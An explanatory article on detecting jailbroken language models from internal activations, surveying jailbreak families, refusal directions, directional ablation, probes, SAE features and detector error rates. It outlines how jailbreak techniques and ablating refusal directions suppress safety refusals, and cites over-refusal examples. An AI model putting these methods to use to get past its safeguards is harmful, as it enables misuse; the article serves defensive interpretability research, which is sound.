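# Detecting a Jailbroken Language Model from Its Internal Activations

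## What would it mean for a model to be in a jailbroken state?

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers train chat models further so that they answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets such a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Many safeguards check the user's prompt or the model's reply for signs of a jailbreak. Other researchers study whether a jailbreak can be recognised from the model's activations, the numbers it computes in turning the prompt into a reply.

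### Safety training and jailbreaks

Safety training comes after a model has learned to predict text. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) describes the usual method, which starts with supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues. Developers often follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of reply that people rate highly, or with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies. The trained model declines harmful requests, often in stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". But training covers a limited range of wordings, and attackers look for wordings outside it.

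Attackers have found many ways to jailbreak a model. One is to append an optimised suffix to a harmful request. The suffix is a string found by a search program and is usually meaningless to a human reader. In role-play, the attacker casts the model as a character or sets the request inside a story. Persuasion uses tactics from human argument, such as invented authority, urgency, flattery or a claim that the model agreed last time. Encoding disguises the request through misspelling, translation or a cipher, so that it no longer resembles the examples in safety training. In many-turn escalation, the attacker starts with something innocent and approaches the goal over several messages, none of which need look alarming by itself. Attackers also combine these techniques. Taxonomies group jailbreaks differently: Giarrusso and colleagues distinguish seven families, while *JailMeter* (2026) has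 a broad class of "implicit" jailbreaks for all those that hide the intent in a benign-looking query.

These attacks can be a gibberish string, a short story or a slow conversation, and they share no vocabulary for a filter to search for. If they all disturb the same computation inside the model, a detector could monitor that computation instead.

### One prompt through a transformer

Suppose a user asks for a guide to cheating in online exams by hacking the exam system. Before the model processes this request, software wraps it in a chat template, a set of special markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the reply should start. The post-instruction tokens are the template tokens between the end of the request and the start of the reply, and they are the same for every request. In Meta's Llama 3 models, they consist of a marker that closes the user's turn and a header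 that assigns the next turn to the assistant.

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length $d$ runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Write $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}$ for the vector of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$. With a few technical details left out, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, give the update as

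$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} = \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(\mathbf{x}_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad \mathbf{x}_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)}).$$

The attention part takes in the vectors of token $i$ and all tokens before it, carrying information from one position to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the token's existing vector, so at any depth the vector equals its starting value plus everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and writes to, where what one layer writes stays until another removes it. Here, an activation is the list of numbers at one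 layer for one token. Most of the activations discussed come from the residual stream.

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector for "exams" cannot reflect the word "hacking" if it comes later. The post-instruction tokens follow the whole request, so their vectors can reflect all of it. The model converts the final vector of the last post-instruction token into a probability for every possible first token of the reply. In Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, refusals generally begin with "I". Arditi and colleagues could therefore estimate how likely a model was to refuse by adding up the probabilities of its typical refusal openers, without generating a reply.

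Chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the prompt lacks the post-instruction tokens. This observation led Zhao, Huang and colleagues to the work in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, and they took it as a hint that refusal forms at those token positions, at least in some cases. The evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because a prompt without these tokens is also unlike those in training, which might itself reduce refusals.

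### Directions, probes, features and circuits

An activation with $d$ numbers is a point in a space of $d$ dimensions, and a direction in that space is a vector $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ of length one. To project an activation $\mathbf{x}$ onto the direction, we compute $\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$ by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. In two dimensions, with $\hat{\mathbf{r}} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\mathbf{x} = (2, 1)$, the projection is $1.2 + 0.8 = 2$. If the direction corresponds to some concept, this number measures how strongly the concept is present. Much research assumes that such directions exist. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge this assumption to be a useful approximation in some settings, with known exceptions, in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Refusal is one of the better-supported cases, since Arditi and colleagues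 found a direction that suppresses refusal when removed and induces it when added. Barez and colleagues caution that even such a direction may not be all of how a model represents refusal.

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. The researcher collects activations from prompts with known labels, say harmful and harmless, and fits a rule that predicts the label. A linear probe computes

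$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x} + b),$$

where the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the offset $b$ come from training and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Geometrically this is again a projection onto a direction, with a cut-off. Probes began as a diagnostic tool for finding out what information a layer holds. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers have since adapted them into active safety monitors.

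Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require anyone to choose a concept in advance. It learns a large dictionary of directions $\phi_1, \phi_2, \ldots$, called SAE features, and approximates each activation as a weighted sum, $\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, in which only a few of the weights $\alpha_i$ are nonzero. Researchers use these features instead of single neurons because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its activity hard to interpret, whereas many SAE features respond to something a person can name. Researchers name the features afterwards by looking at the texts on which they are active. Some features turn out to have no effect on the model's behaviour.

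A circuit is a set of components or features, together with the causal links among them, that produces a behaviour. A refusal circuit might run from attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) that detect the harmful words, through later layers, to the first tokens of an apology. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) orders probing, intervention and circuit analysis from least to most ambitious. A probe can show that a model encodes a property. To show that a component causes a behaviour, researchers have to intervene on the component and see the behaviour change. Circuit analysis aims to find the algorithm that connects the input to the behaviour.

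### Request, attempt, success

"Jailbreak detection" can refer to any of three targets.

A harmful request is defined by its content, so the exam-hacking request is harmful however the user phrases it and whatever the model replies. A jailbreak attempt is a prompt built to get past a refusal. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) targets these attempts, with a detector that classifies prompts as benign instructions or jailbreak attempts from the activations of a single pass through the model. Whether a jailbreak succeeds depends on both the prompt and the model, because a prompt that works on one model may fail on another. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) targets success, using probes that read the last token of the prompt to predict whether the attack would work. The probes were over 80% accurate on three models for types of attack that were in the training data.

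Jailbreak attempts can far outnumber successes. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested a model from the AI company Anthropic on jailbreak attempts that they had held back from training. The model alone refused 14% of them, and the system refused over 95% when classifiers were added to screen inputs and outputs. A perfect detector of attempts would have flagged every prompt in both conditions, so its output would not have shown this difference.

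A request can be harmful or harmless, and the model can comply or refuse, which gives four cases. Zhao and colleagues sort their data into the same four. The examples here are invented.

| | Model refuses | Model accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | A role-play prompt asks for the exam-hacking guide, and the model declines. | A prompt full of false credentials asks for the same guide, and the model writes it. |
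| Harmless request | A user asks how to kill a frozen program, and the model declines. | A user asks for a pirate's speech on the benefits of college, and the model writes it. |

The declined role-play prompt is a harmful request and an unsuccessful jailbreak attempt, so a detector of attempts should flag it but a detector of successes should not. Refusing to help with the frozen program is over-refusal, probably triggered by the word "kill". A detector that treats signs of refusal as signs of harm will flag this innocent user. It may also miss the prompt with false credentials, which is harmful but was not refused. The pirate's speech can cause a false alarm in a detector of attempts that has learned to recognise role-play rather than its misuse.

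A model can accept a harmful request without having been jailbroken. Models sometimes comply with harmful requests stated in plain words, which is a failure of safety training. Zhao and colleagues built their group of accepted harmful instructions from requests of this kind, without jailbreak templates.

If a model refuses every harmful prompt in a training set and complies with every harmless one, researchers can't tell from the results whether a detector has learned to recognize harmfulness or refusal. Arditi and colleagues filtered their validation and test prompts this way, which suited their study of refusal. A detector of successful jailbreaks also needs examples of harmful prompts that the model complies with and harmless ones that it refuses. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) distinguishes the user's requests from the model's assistance by giving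 its probes a separate threshold for each. It also counts an alarm on a harmless reply as a false positive, even when the surrounding conversation is harmful.

Success is also the hardest target to label. Arditi and colleagues scored each reply twice, once for refusal phrases and once, with a separate safety model, for harmful content, because the two scores can disagree. One of their modified models answered a request for a bomb tutorial without refusing, but gave a harmless recipe based on baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt. Another opened with a refusal phrase and then outlined how to break into a secure facility. Automated judges also make mistakes. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) checked by hand 40 replies that one widely used benchmark had labelled harmful, and found that only 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm. They therefore report how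 many attack prompts a detector catches, without claiming that it prevents that many harmful outputs.

As a working definition, a jailbroken state is the pattern of activations in a model that is about to comply, or is complying, with a harmful request because of a jailbreak. The definition includes models that are about to comply because the relevant change may come early. *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress directions for harmfulness and refusal before the model generates anything. The definition excludes plain failures by requiring that the same model would have refused the same request without the jailbreak. It leaves open the empirical question of whether all jailbreaks produce one shared pattern.

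### Why not just read the text?

One advantage of a probe is that it needs little extra computation. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers are themselves language models, and running them added 23.7% to the computation needed to serve the main model. A probe reuses activations that the model already computes, so it adds little more than a weighted sum (*Same Probe, Different Numbers*, 2026). *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites an estimate that a probe takes roughly a millionth of the computation of a separate language model used as a monitor.

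Many jailbreaks keep the harmful intent and change the wording, and Tehabsim and colleagues suggest that activations may still show signs of that intent when the wording no longer does. A prompt's activations contain only what could be worked out from the text and the model's weights, but the model has already deciphered or translated the prompt, and a simple classifier may be able to detect the result. There is a stronger case for using activations to detect whether a jailbreak succeeded, because success depends on the particular model, and a filter that sees only the prompt has no access to that model.

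Text-based detection sometimes works better than detection from a model's internals. Tehabsim and colleagues included a simple text-based baseline, windowed perplexity, which measures how improbable a stretch of text is. Averaged over twelve families of attack, it did little better than chance. But on three of the four models, it detected every prompt in one family of suffix attacks with a false-alarm rate of only about 1%. At that rate, the detectors based on the models' internals detected almost none of those prompts.

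### Counting a detector's mistakes

Most detectors output a score and flag any case that scores above a threshold the operator picks. The false positive rate is the share of benign cases wrongly flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful cases missed. What counts as a harmful case depends on what the detector is meant to detect, so a false negative rate for jailbreak attempts is not comparable to one for successful jailbreaks. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and usually raises the false negative rate. Operators commonly choose an acceptable false positive rate, say 1%, and set the threshold so that 1% of a sample of benign prompts score above it.

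Even a low false positive rate matters because most users are harmless. Suppose a service receives a million benign prompts and a thousand jailbreak attempts in a day. A detector of jailbreak attempts with a 1% false positive rate and a 20% false negative rate would raise 10,000 false alarms and 800 correct ones, so about 93% of its alarms would be wrong.

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with the AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC), which is the probability that the detector scores a random harmful case above a random benign one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC is convenient for comparing detectors because it needs no threshold, but it can badly mislead about how well a detector works in use. Suppose every attack scores higher than 92% of benign prompts but lower than the remaining 8%. The AUC is 0.92, yet a detector whose threshold flags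 only the top 5% of benign prompts catches no attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues found almost exactly this on Llama 3, where one detector had an AUC of 0.918 for the suffix attacks but caught only 0.2% of them with its threshold set for 5% false positives.

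## How is a refusal direction found, and is there only one?

Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. They then added this direction to the model's activations, or removed it, to see whether refusals changed. The method is designed to yield a single vector, so it doesn't show whether other directions would also change refusals, but later studies have found several that do.

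### Comparing averages

The training data were 128 harmful instructions, drawn from public collections such as AdvBench, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of everyday tasks ("Put together a memorial day speech"). Arditi and colleagues ran each instruction through the model and recorded the residual stream at every layer for every post-instruction token. For layer $l$ and token position $i$, they computed one average over the harmful prompts and one over the harmless prompts:

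$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad \boldsymbol{\nu}_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t).$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t)$ is the activation for prompt $t$. The difference-in-means is

$$\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_i^{(l)} - \boldsymbol{\nu}_i^{(l)}.$$

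Prompts differ in topic, length and tone. Differences that occur at random within both sets tend to average out, while systematic differences between the sets remain. The method doesn't separate one systematic difference from another, so if the harmful prompts were also blunter than the harmless ones, bluntness would be part of the vector.

Suppose an activation had only three numbers, with a harmful mean of $(3, 4, 1)$ and a harmless mean of $(0, 0, 1)$. The difference is $(3, 4, 0)$, where the third entry is zero because it is the same in both means. The length of this vector, $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, is the distance between the two means. Dividing the vector by its length gives the unit vector $\hat{\mathbf{r}} = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$.

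### Adding and removing a direction

A difference between averages does not show that the model makes any use of it. Arditi and colleagues tested this with two interventions. Activation addition adds the whole difference vector to an activation:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{r}.$$

Adding the vector moves the activation of a harmless request towards the average for harmful requests. The vector was added at every token position, but only at the layer it came from.

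Directional ablation removes whatever part of an activation lies along the direction:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}.$$

To remove the direction's component from an activation $\mathbf{x}$, we multiply the projection $\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$ by $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ and subtract the result from $\mathbf{x}$. In the toy example, the activation $(2, 3, 1)$ has a projection of $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 3 = 3.6$. Subtracting $3.6 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.16, 2.88, 0)$ leaves $(-0.16, 0.12, 1)$, whose projection onto $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is zero. Everything at right angles to the direction, including the third entry, is unchanged. Arditi and colleagues repeated the subtraction at every token position and after every attention and MLP step, because a later layer could otherwise add the component back.

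Addition tests whether the direction is sufficient to cause a refusal, and ablation tests whether the model can still refuse without it.

### Choosing among the candidates

Each combination of layer and position gives its own difference vector. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five post-instruction tokens, so it has 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues compared them on a separate validation set of 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. They looked for the candidate whose ablation most reduced the model's tendency to refuse harmful prompts, subject to three conditions:

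- Adding the candidate had to make refusal of the harmless prompts more likely than not, on average.
- Ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts almost unchanged.
- It could not come from the last fifth of the layers. A vector so close to the output might work just by blocking the word "I", with which many refusals begin.

The selected vector came from the last post-instruction token in nine of the 13 models studied. In both Llama 3 models, it came from the marker that closes the user's turn. The layer varied more, from about a quarter of the way through Llama 2 70B to about three quarters of the way through Qwen 72B. A refusal direction is therefore specific to one model, and a detector built on it needs a new search for each model.

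### The causal tests

The 13 open chat models came from five families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues gave each model 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a benchmark covering topics such as malware, fraud and harassment. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of them. When the researchers ablated the chosen direction, the models refused less often and produced unsafe replies.

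The opposite test used 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, which the models normally answer. Adding the direction made the models refuse these too. Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". The effect was much stronger in some models than in others. On the validation prompts, the average log-odds of refusal after addition (zero means refusal is as likely as not) were 7.7 in Llama 3 8B but only 0.13 in Llama 3 70B.

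With the direction ablated, most of the models scored about as well as before on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic. This suggests that ablation didn't stop them refusing simply by damaging them. The exception was TruthfulQA, whose questions touch on misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. Scores on it fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family. This is not surprising, because some of the questions are close to topics that models refuse.

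In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) ran a related test on the open model OLMo-3 7B. Ablating the refusal direction cut the refusal rate from 25% to zero but barely changed the model's score on moral judgements. The direction also seems to come largely from the later training that turns a text predictor into a chat model. Reblitz-Richardson applied the same contrast to a published checkpoint from before that training, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.155, where 1 means they coincide and 0 means they are at right angles.

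Arditi and colleagues use the name "refusal direction" to describe what the direction does, and say that its meaning remains unclear. It might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing that a person could easily name. They could not tell from their data, because the harmful prompts were also the ones the models refused. They call the work an existence proof. The tests show that each of the 13 models has a direction with these effects, but do not rule out other such directions.

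### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by their effects instead of by comparing average activations. They started from a random vector and adjusted it in small steps, much as one trains a neural network, to find one that induced refusal when added, suppressed refusal when ablated, and otherwise left answers to harmless requests unchanged. They did this for models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

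Ablating the resulting directions suppressed refusal about as well as ablating the difference-in-means, with fewer side effects. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the difference-in-means lowered the TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 47.8, while ablating the optimised direction lowered it only to 51.4. Part of the difference-in-means therefore seems to be unnecessary for refusal.

They went on to look for whole regions of refusal directions, which they call concept cones. Take $N$ unit vectors $\mathbf{b}_1, \ldots, \mathbf{b}_N$ at right angles to one another. The cone they span is

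$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \mathbf{b}_i \;\Big|\; \lambda_i \geq 0 \Big\} \setminus \{\mathbf{0}\}.$$

This region contains every mixture of the basis vectors with no negative weights, except the zero vector. In the toy example, $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$ span a quarter of a plane, and $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ lies inside it. The definition excludes negative weights because they could make one part of the mixture work against refusal while another part promotes it. The region counts as a refusal cone only if every direction in it passes both the addition test and the ablation test.

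Wollschläger and colleagues checked each cone by drawing 256 directions from it and ablating them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. As they added dimensions, more of the sampled directions had little effect. This happened less in larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family. A plausible reason is that their activations have more dimensions, with 5,120 in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model.

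Two directions at right angles can still depend on each other. Ablating one changes the input to the next layer, which may then add less of the other to the activations. Wollschläger and colleagues paired the difference-in-means direction with an optimised vector at right angles to it, and observed this effect whichever of the two they ablated. They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other direction unchanged at every layer considered.

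Several refusal directions came close to meeting this condition. Each new one was harder to find and generally weaker than the last, although all of them suppressed refusal more than a random vector did. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together worked better than ablating one, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. However, they optimised every direction towards the same target replies, which they had produced by intervening on the difference-in-means direction, so the search may have favoured variations on that direction.

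Refusal directions may also differ greatly in how much they affect refusal. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) ranks several directions in Qwen 3 8B by importance. Ablation became clearly less effective when it left out the top direction. Adding the top direction induced refusal, as expected, but adding the second soon made the model produce nonsense, and adding the third, fourth or fifth had little or no effect. The paper notes that an implementation mistake could explain part of this.

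### Eleven kinds of refusal

A model may decline a request because it is dangerous, incomplete or beyond what a text model can do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. Six concerned safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four covered requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond the model's abilities or addressed to it as if it were human. The last came from XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal that includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous. For each direction, they used 32 prompts that called for refusal and 32 benign ones.

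The directions differed considerably. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for hate speech and for help with crimes had a cosine similarity of 0.92, but typical pairs had similarities between 0.4 and 0.6. The directions for over-refusal and for incomplete requests were almost perpendicular, with a similarity of −0.06. Directions computed from different samples of the same category had similarities of about 0.96 or more, so random variation in the prompts does not explain these differences.

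Joad and colleagues then added each direction in turn while the model answered 200 test prompts, half harmful and half benign. They had chosen the prompts so that the unmodified model refused half of each group. At high strength, each of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of each group. Most directions had similar effects in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, but the direction for incomplete requests left Qwen's refusal rates at about 50%.

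They describe the directions as acting like one shared control knob. The directions' effects differ more at lower strength. At a moderate setting in Gemma, the direction for requests that treat the model as human made the model refuse 38% of benign prompts, while the direction for professional advice made it refuse 82%. The effects are similar at high strength partly because any sufficiently strong push makes the model refuse nearly everything.

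The wording of the refusals did depend on the direction. Joad and colleagues asked Gemma how to steal money from an old lady. When they added the direction for humanising requests, Gemma replied that it was an AI and not capable of stealing. When they added the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it did not understand.

The directions differed more in their effects when they were ablated than when they were added. In Gemma, removing any one category's direction stopped at most 14% of refusals of harmful prompts, and under 2% for most categories. Directions from mixed sources worked much better. The main results give success rates of 70% to 87% for a mixed direction across the three models, but these match the best runs among several ways of building the direction in the appendix. The plain mixture of all 11 categories averaged 35% to 46% over five random draws of prompts. In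 Qwen 7B, the five draws ranged from 17% to 64%, so the choice of a few dozen prompts can change the result a lot.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions are needed to control refusal reliably. They compared subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions to find where extra dimensions stopped helping. For refusals that come from safety training, one dimension was enough in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Different extraction methods gave different directions that worked about equally well.

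They also studied refusals that occur because a prompt tells the model to turn down every request, even a question about nuclear fusion. Five dimensions did not reliably control these refusals. Ablating those dimensions had little effect on the refusals in Llama and made Qwen's replies incoherent. Ablating the safety direction did little to suppress them either. This evidence is limited to two fairly small models, but it suggests that "refusal direction" is too broad a name for what Arditi and colleagues found. Their direction controls refusals of harmful requests, and other mechanisms can produce the same apologetic wording.

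### How one direction can be enough

A direction can control refusal completely while carrying only part of the information that refusal depends on. Suppose the later layers of the toy model produce a refusal whenever the first two entries of the activation add up to more than 5. The harmful mean $(3, 4, 1)$ gives 7, so the model refuses, and the harmless mean $(0, 0, 1)$ gives 0, so it complies.

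Ablating $(1, 0, 0)$ from the harmful mean leaves $(0, 4, 1)$ and lowers the total to 4, so the model complies. Ablating $(0, 1, 0)$ instead leaves $(3, 0, 1)$ and lowers the total to 3, so the model also complies. Adding six units of either direction to the harmless mean raises the total to 6, and the model refuses. Both directions therefore pass both causal tests, as does every direction in the cone between them, including the difference-in-means. Yet the model's rule depends on two numbers, and $(1, 0, 0)$ captures only one of them.

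The toy model has a two-dimensional cone of refusal directions even though it has only one rule for refusing, so a cone is weak evidence that a model has several refusal mechanisms. The gain from ablating several directions together is also inconclusive, because removing both entries in the toy model lowers the total more than removing one. The independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found suggest that a model carries several separate signals, but these could all feed into the same decision.

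Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, provide some evidence that refusal vectors that differ at the layer where they are added can act through much the same later computation. They obtained refusal vectors in three ways for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and added them at the same layer. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but when the researchers traced which connections between model components carried each vector's effect, the sets overlapped by about 90%. The connections found for one vector also reproduced most of the effect of another, whereas a random set twice as large reproduced less than a tenth.

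The toy rule also shows why adding a direction can cause refusal even when ablating it doesn't prevent refusal, as happened for many of Joad and colleagues' categories. The direction $(0.28, 0, 0.96)$ lies mostly along the irrelevant third entry. Adding 20 units of it to the harmless mean raises the first entry to 5.6, and the model refuses. Ablating it from the harmful mean lowers the total only from 7 to about 6.5, and the model still refuses. Adding enough of a loosely related direction can cause refusal, so success with addition alone is weak evidence that a direction captures the model's normal reason for refusing.

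### What a detector misses when it reads only one direction

The simplest detector would apply a threshold to the activations' projection onto the refusal direction, but this projection can be low both for harmless requests and for successful jailbreaks. Arditi and colleagues saw the latter with an adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B. The detector therefore needs another sign that the request is harmful.

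A jailbreak might also work through a signal that the detector does not read. In the toy model, suppose a prompt changes the activation from $(3, 4, 1)$ to $(3, 1, 1)$. The total falls to 4 and the model complies, but the reading of a detector that uses only the first entry stays at 3. Real prompts can change the activation along directions other than the difference-in-means. Wollschläger and colleagues found suffixes that strongly reduced the expression of one of their independent directions, and these suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time.

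A direction that works best for controlling a model may not be the best predictor of its behavior. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) searched for a direction that predicts whether small Qwen models will refuse or comply. No single direction from a search over matched contrasts had an AUC above 0.73, but a linear probe trained on the full activation reached about 0.85. The probe also uses a single direction, but its weights are trained for prediction, so it can combine weak evidence from many dimensions. This gap may not be general, since a single direction was enough in another small model, SmolLM2.

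The refusal direction also depends on which prompts are compared. The usual direction comes from comparing refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones, but a detector of successful jailbreaks has to distinguish refused harmful requests from answered harmful ones. Joad and colleagues computed a direction for each comparison in Gemma 2 9B and found a cosine similarity of only 0.47 between them. When they compared refused and answered requests among harmless prompts alone, the similarity to the usual direction was about 0.10. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) also finds that the direction for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, differs from the general refusal direction, and that activations spread over more dimensions during over-refusal than during refusals of harmful requests. A detector that works well on the usual comparison may therefore do much worse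 at distinguishing refused harmful requests from answered ones.

When a model reasons at length before it answers, a projection taken at the end of the prompt comes before that reasoning, so even an accurate reading may not match what the model goes on to do. Reblitz-Richardson found that in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the reasoning could change whether the model refused, in either direction.

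## Which features and components produce a refusal?

Comparing average activations yields a refusal direction but doesn't show which parts of the model write it into the residual stream. To find those parts, researchers break activations into smaller pieces, such as the outputs of individual layers or SAE features, and test which pieces a refusal depends on. They have found many of these pieces and roughly what order the pieces act in, but no published circuit fully explains refusal.

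### What each layer adds to the refusal direction

The residual stream is a running sum, so its projection onto a direction is also a sum. Write $\mathbf{a}_i^{(l)}$ and $\mathbf{m}_i^{(l)}$ for what the attention and MLP parts of layer $l$ add to the vector of token $i$. After $L$ layers, numbered from 0, the projection is

$$\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}_i^{(L)} = \hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}_i^{(0)} + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} \hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{a}_i^{(l)} + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} \hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{m}_i^{(l)}.$$

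Direct feature attribution computes each of these terms separately to show which components write the direction. Researchers can also split each attention term by head, as Arditi and colleagues did when studying an adversarial suffix.

With the toy direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, an MLP layer that adds $(1, 2, 5)$ contributes $0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2$. A layer that adds $(0, 0, 9)$ contributes 0, even if a later layer responds to the third entry by adding $(3, 4, 0)$. The method credits only the component that makes the final addition, not the earlier components that caused it.

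In *Analysing the Refusal Circuit in Gemma 2b IT*, Tan applied this method to pairs of instructions that differ in one word, such as a request for a manual on assembling a bomb and the same request for a table. The projections for the two prompts diverged after layer 3 and continued to do so until about layer 12 of 18. MLP layers 6 to 12 produced most of the difference, while a few attention layers reduced it.

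Tan then used activation patching, which replaces activations from the harmful prompt with those from its harmless partner, to test whether the model needed these contributions. Patching a single layer's output had almost no effect. Tan's explanation is that many components write the direction together and later ones make up for a missing contribution, an effect called self-repair. Patching together eight attention heads that carry information from the harmful word to the last token moved the refusal score 90% of the way to its harmless value. But the same heads did not seem to matter for more varied prompts. Tan calls the work a largely negative result and doubts that a crisp refusal circuit exists. The study is small and informal, written as an application to a research programme, but later work with SAEs also found signs of self-repair.

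### From harm features to refusal features

One layer's output can serve many purposes at once, so researchers also test individual SAE features. Ablating a set $S$ of features subtracts their weighted directions from the activation and leaves the rest alone, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i \phi_i.$$

If the model stops refusing, the refusal depended on at least some of the features in $S$. A stronger intervention multiplies the weights $\alpha_i$ by a negative number, which pushes the activation in the opposite direction.

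The difficulty is choosing $S$ from tens of thousands of features per layer. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, narrowed the choice in two steps for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each layer, they kept the ten features whose directions were most similar to the refusal direction. They then estimated how much each of these features affected the first token of the reply:

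$$\mathrm{IE}_i \approx (\alpha_i' - \alpha_i)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial \alpha_i}.$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the feature's normal weight, $\alpha_i'$ is its weight when the refusal direction is ablated, and $m$ is the probability of a compliant first token minus the probability of "I". Using the derivative, which measures how fast $m$ changes with the weight, avoids running the model again for every feature. The 20 features with the largest effects formed the set for that prompt.

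Gemma needed both steps. Without the similarity filter, the estimates picked out features for creativity and programming syntax. Similarity alone worked in Llama but not in Gemma. When Yeo and colleagues suppressed the selected features, both models complied with harmful requests from three benchmarks. Accuracy on school mathematics barely changed, and accuracy on science questions fell by at most about four percentage points, in Llama. Because they selected the features on the same prompts they tested, the result shows that a small set can control a known refusal. It doesn't show that one fixed set will work on new requests.

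To separate harm from refusal, Yeo and colleagues repeated the search for seven categories of harmful request, including fraud and physical harm. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in the sets for all seven categories. Suppressing these shared features prevented far more refusals than suppressing the features specific to a category, even on requests from that category. They therefore call the shared features refusal features and the others harm features.

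They then suppressed only the harm features, and the refusal features' activation on the post-instruction tokens fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing a random set of 100 times as many features reduced it by only 5% and 19%. This is good evidence that the harm features help to activate the refusal features. The names "harm" and "refusal" are less reliable, because they depend on how widely the categories share a feature and not on its meaning. For example, the automatic description of one refusal feature in Llama is "references to advertising and promotional content".

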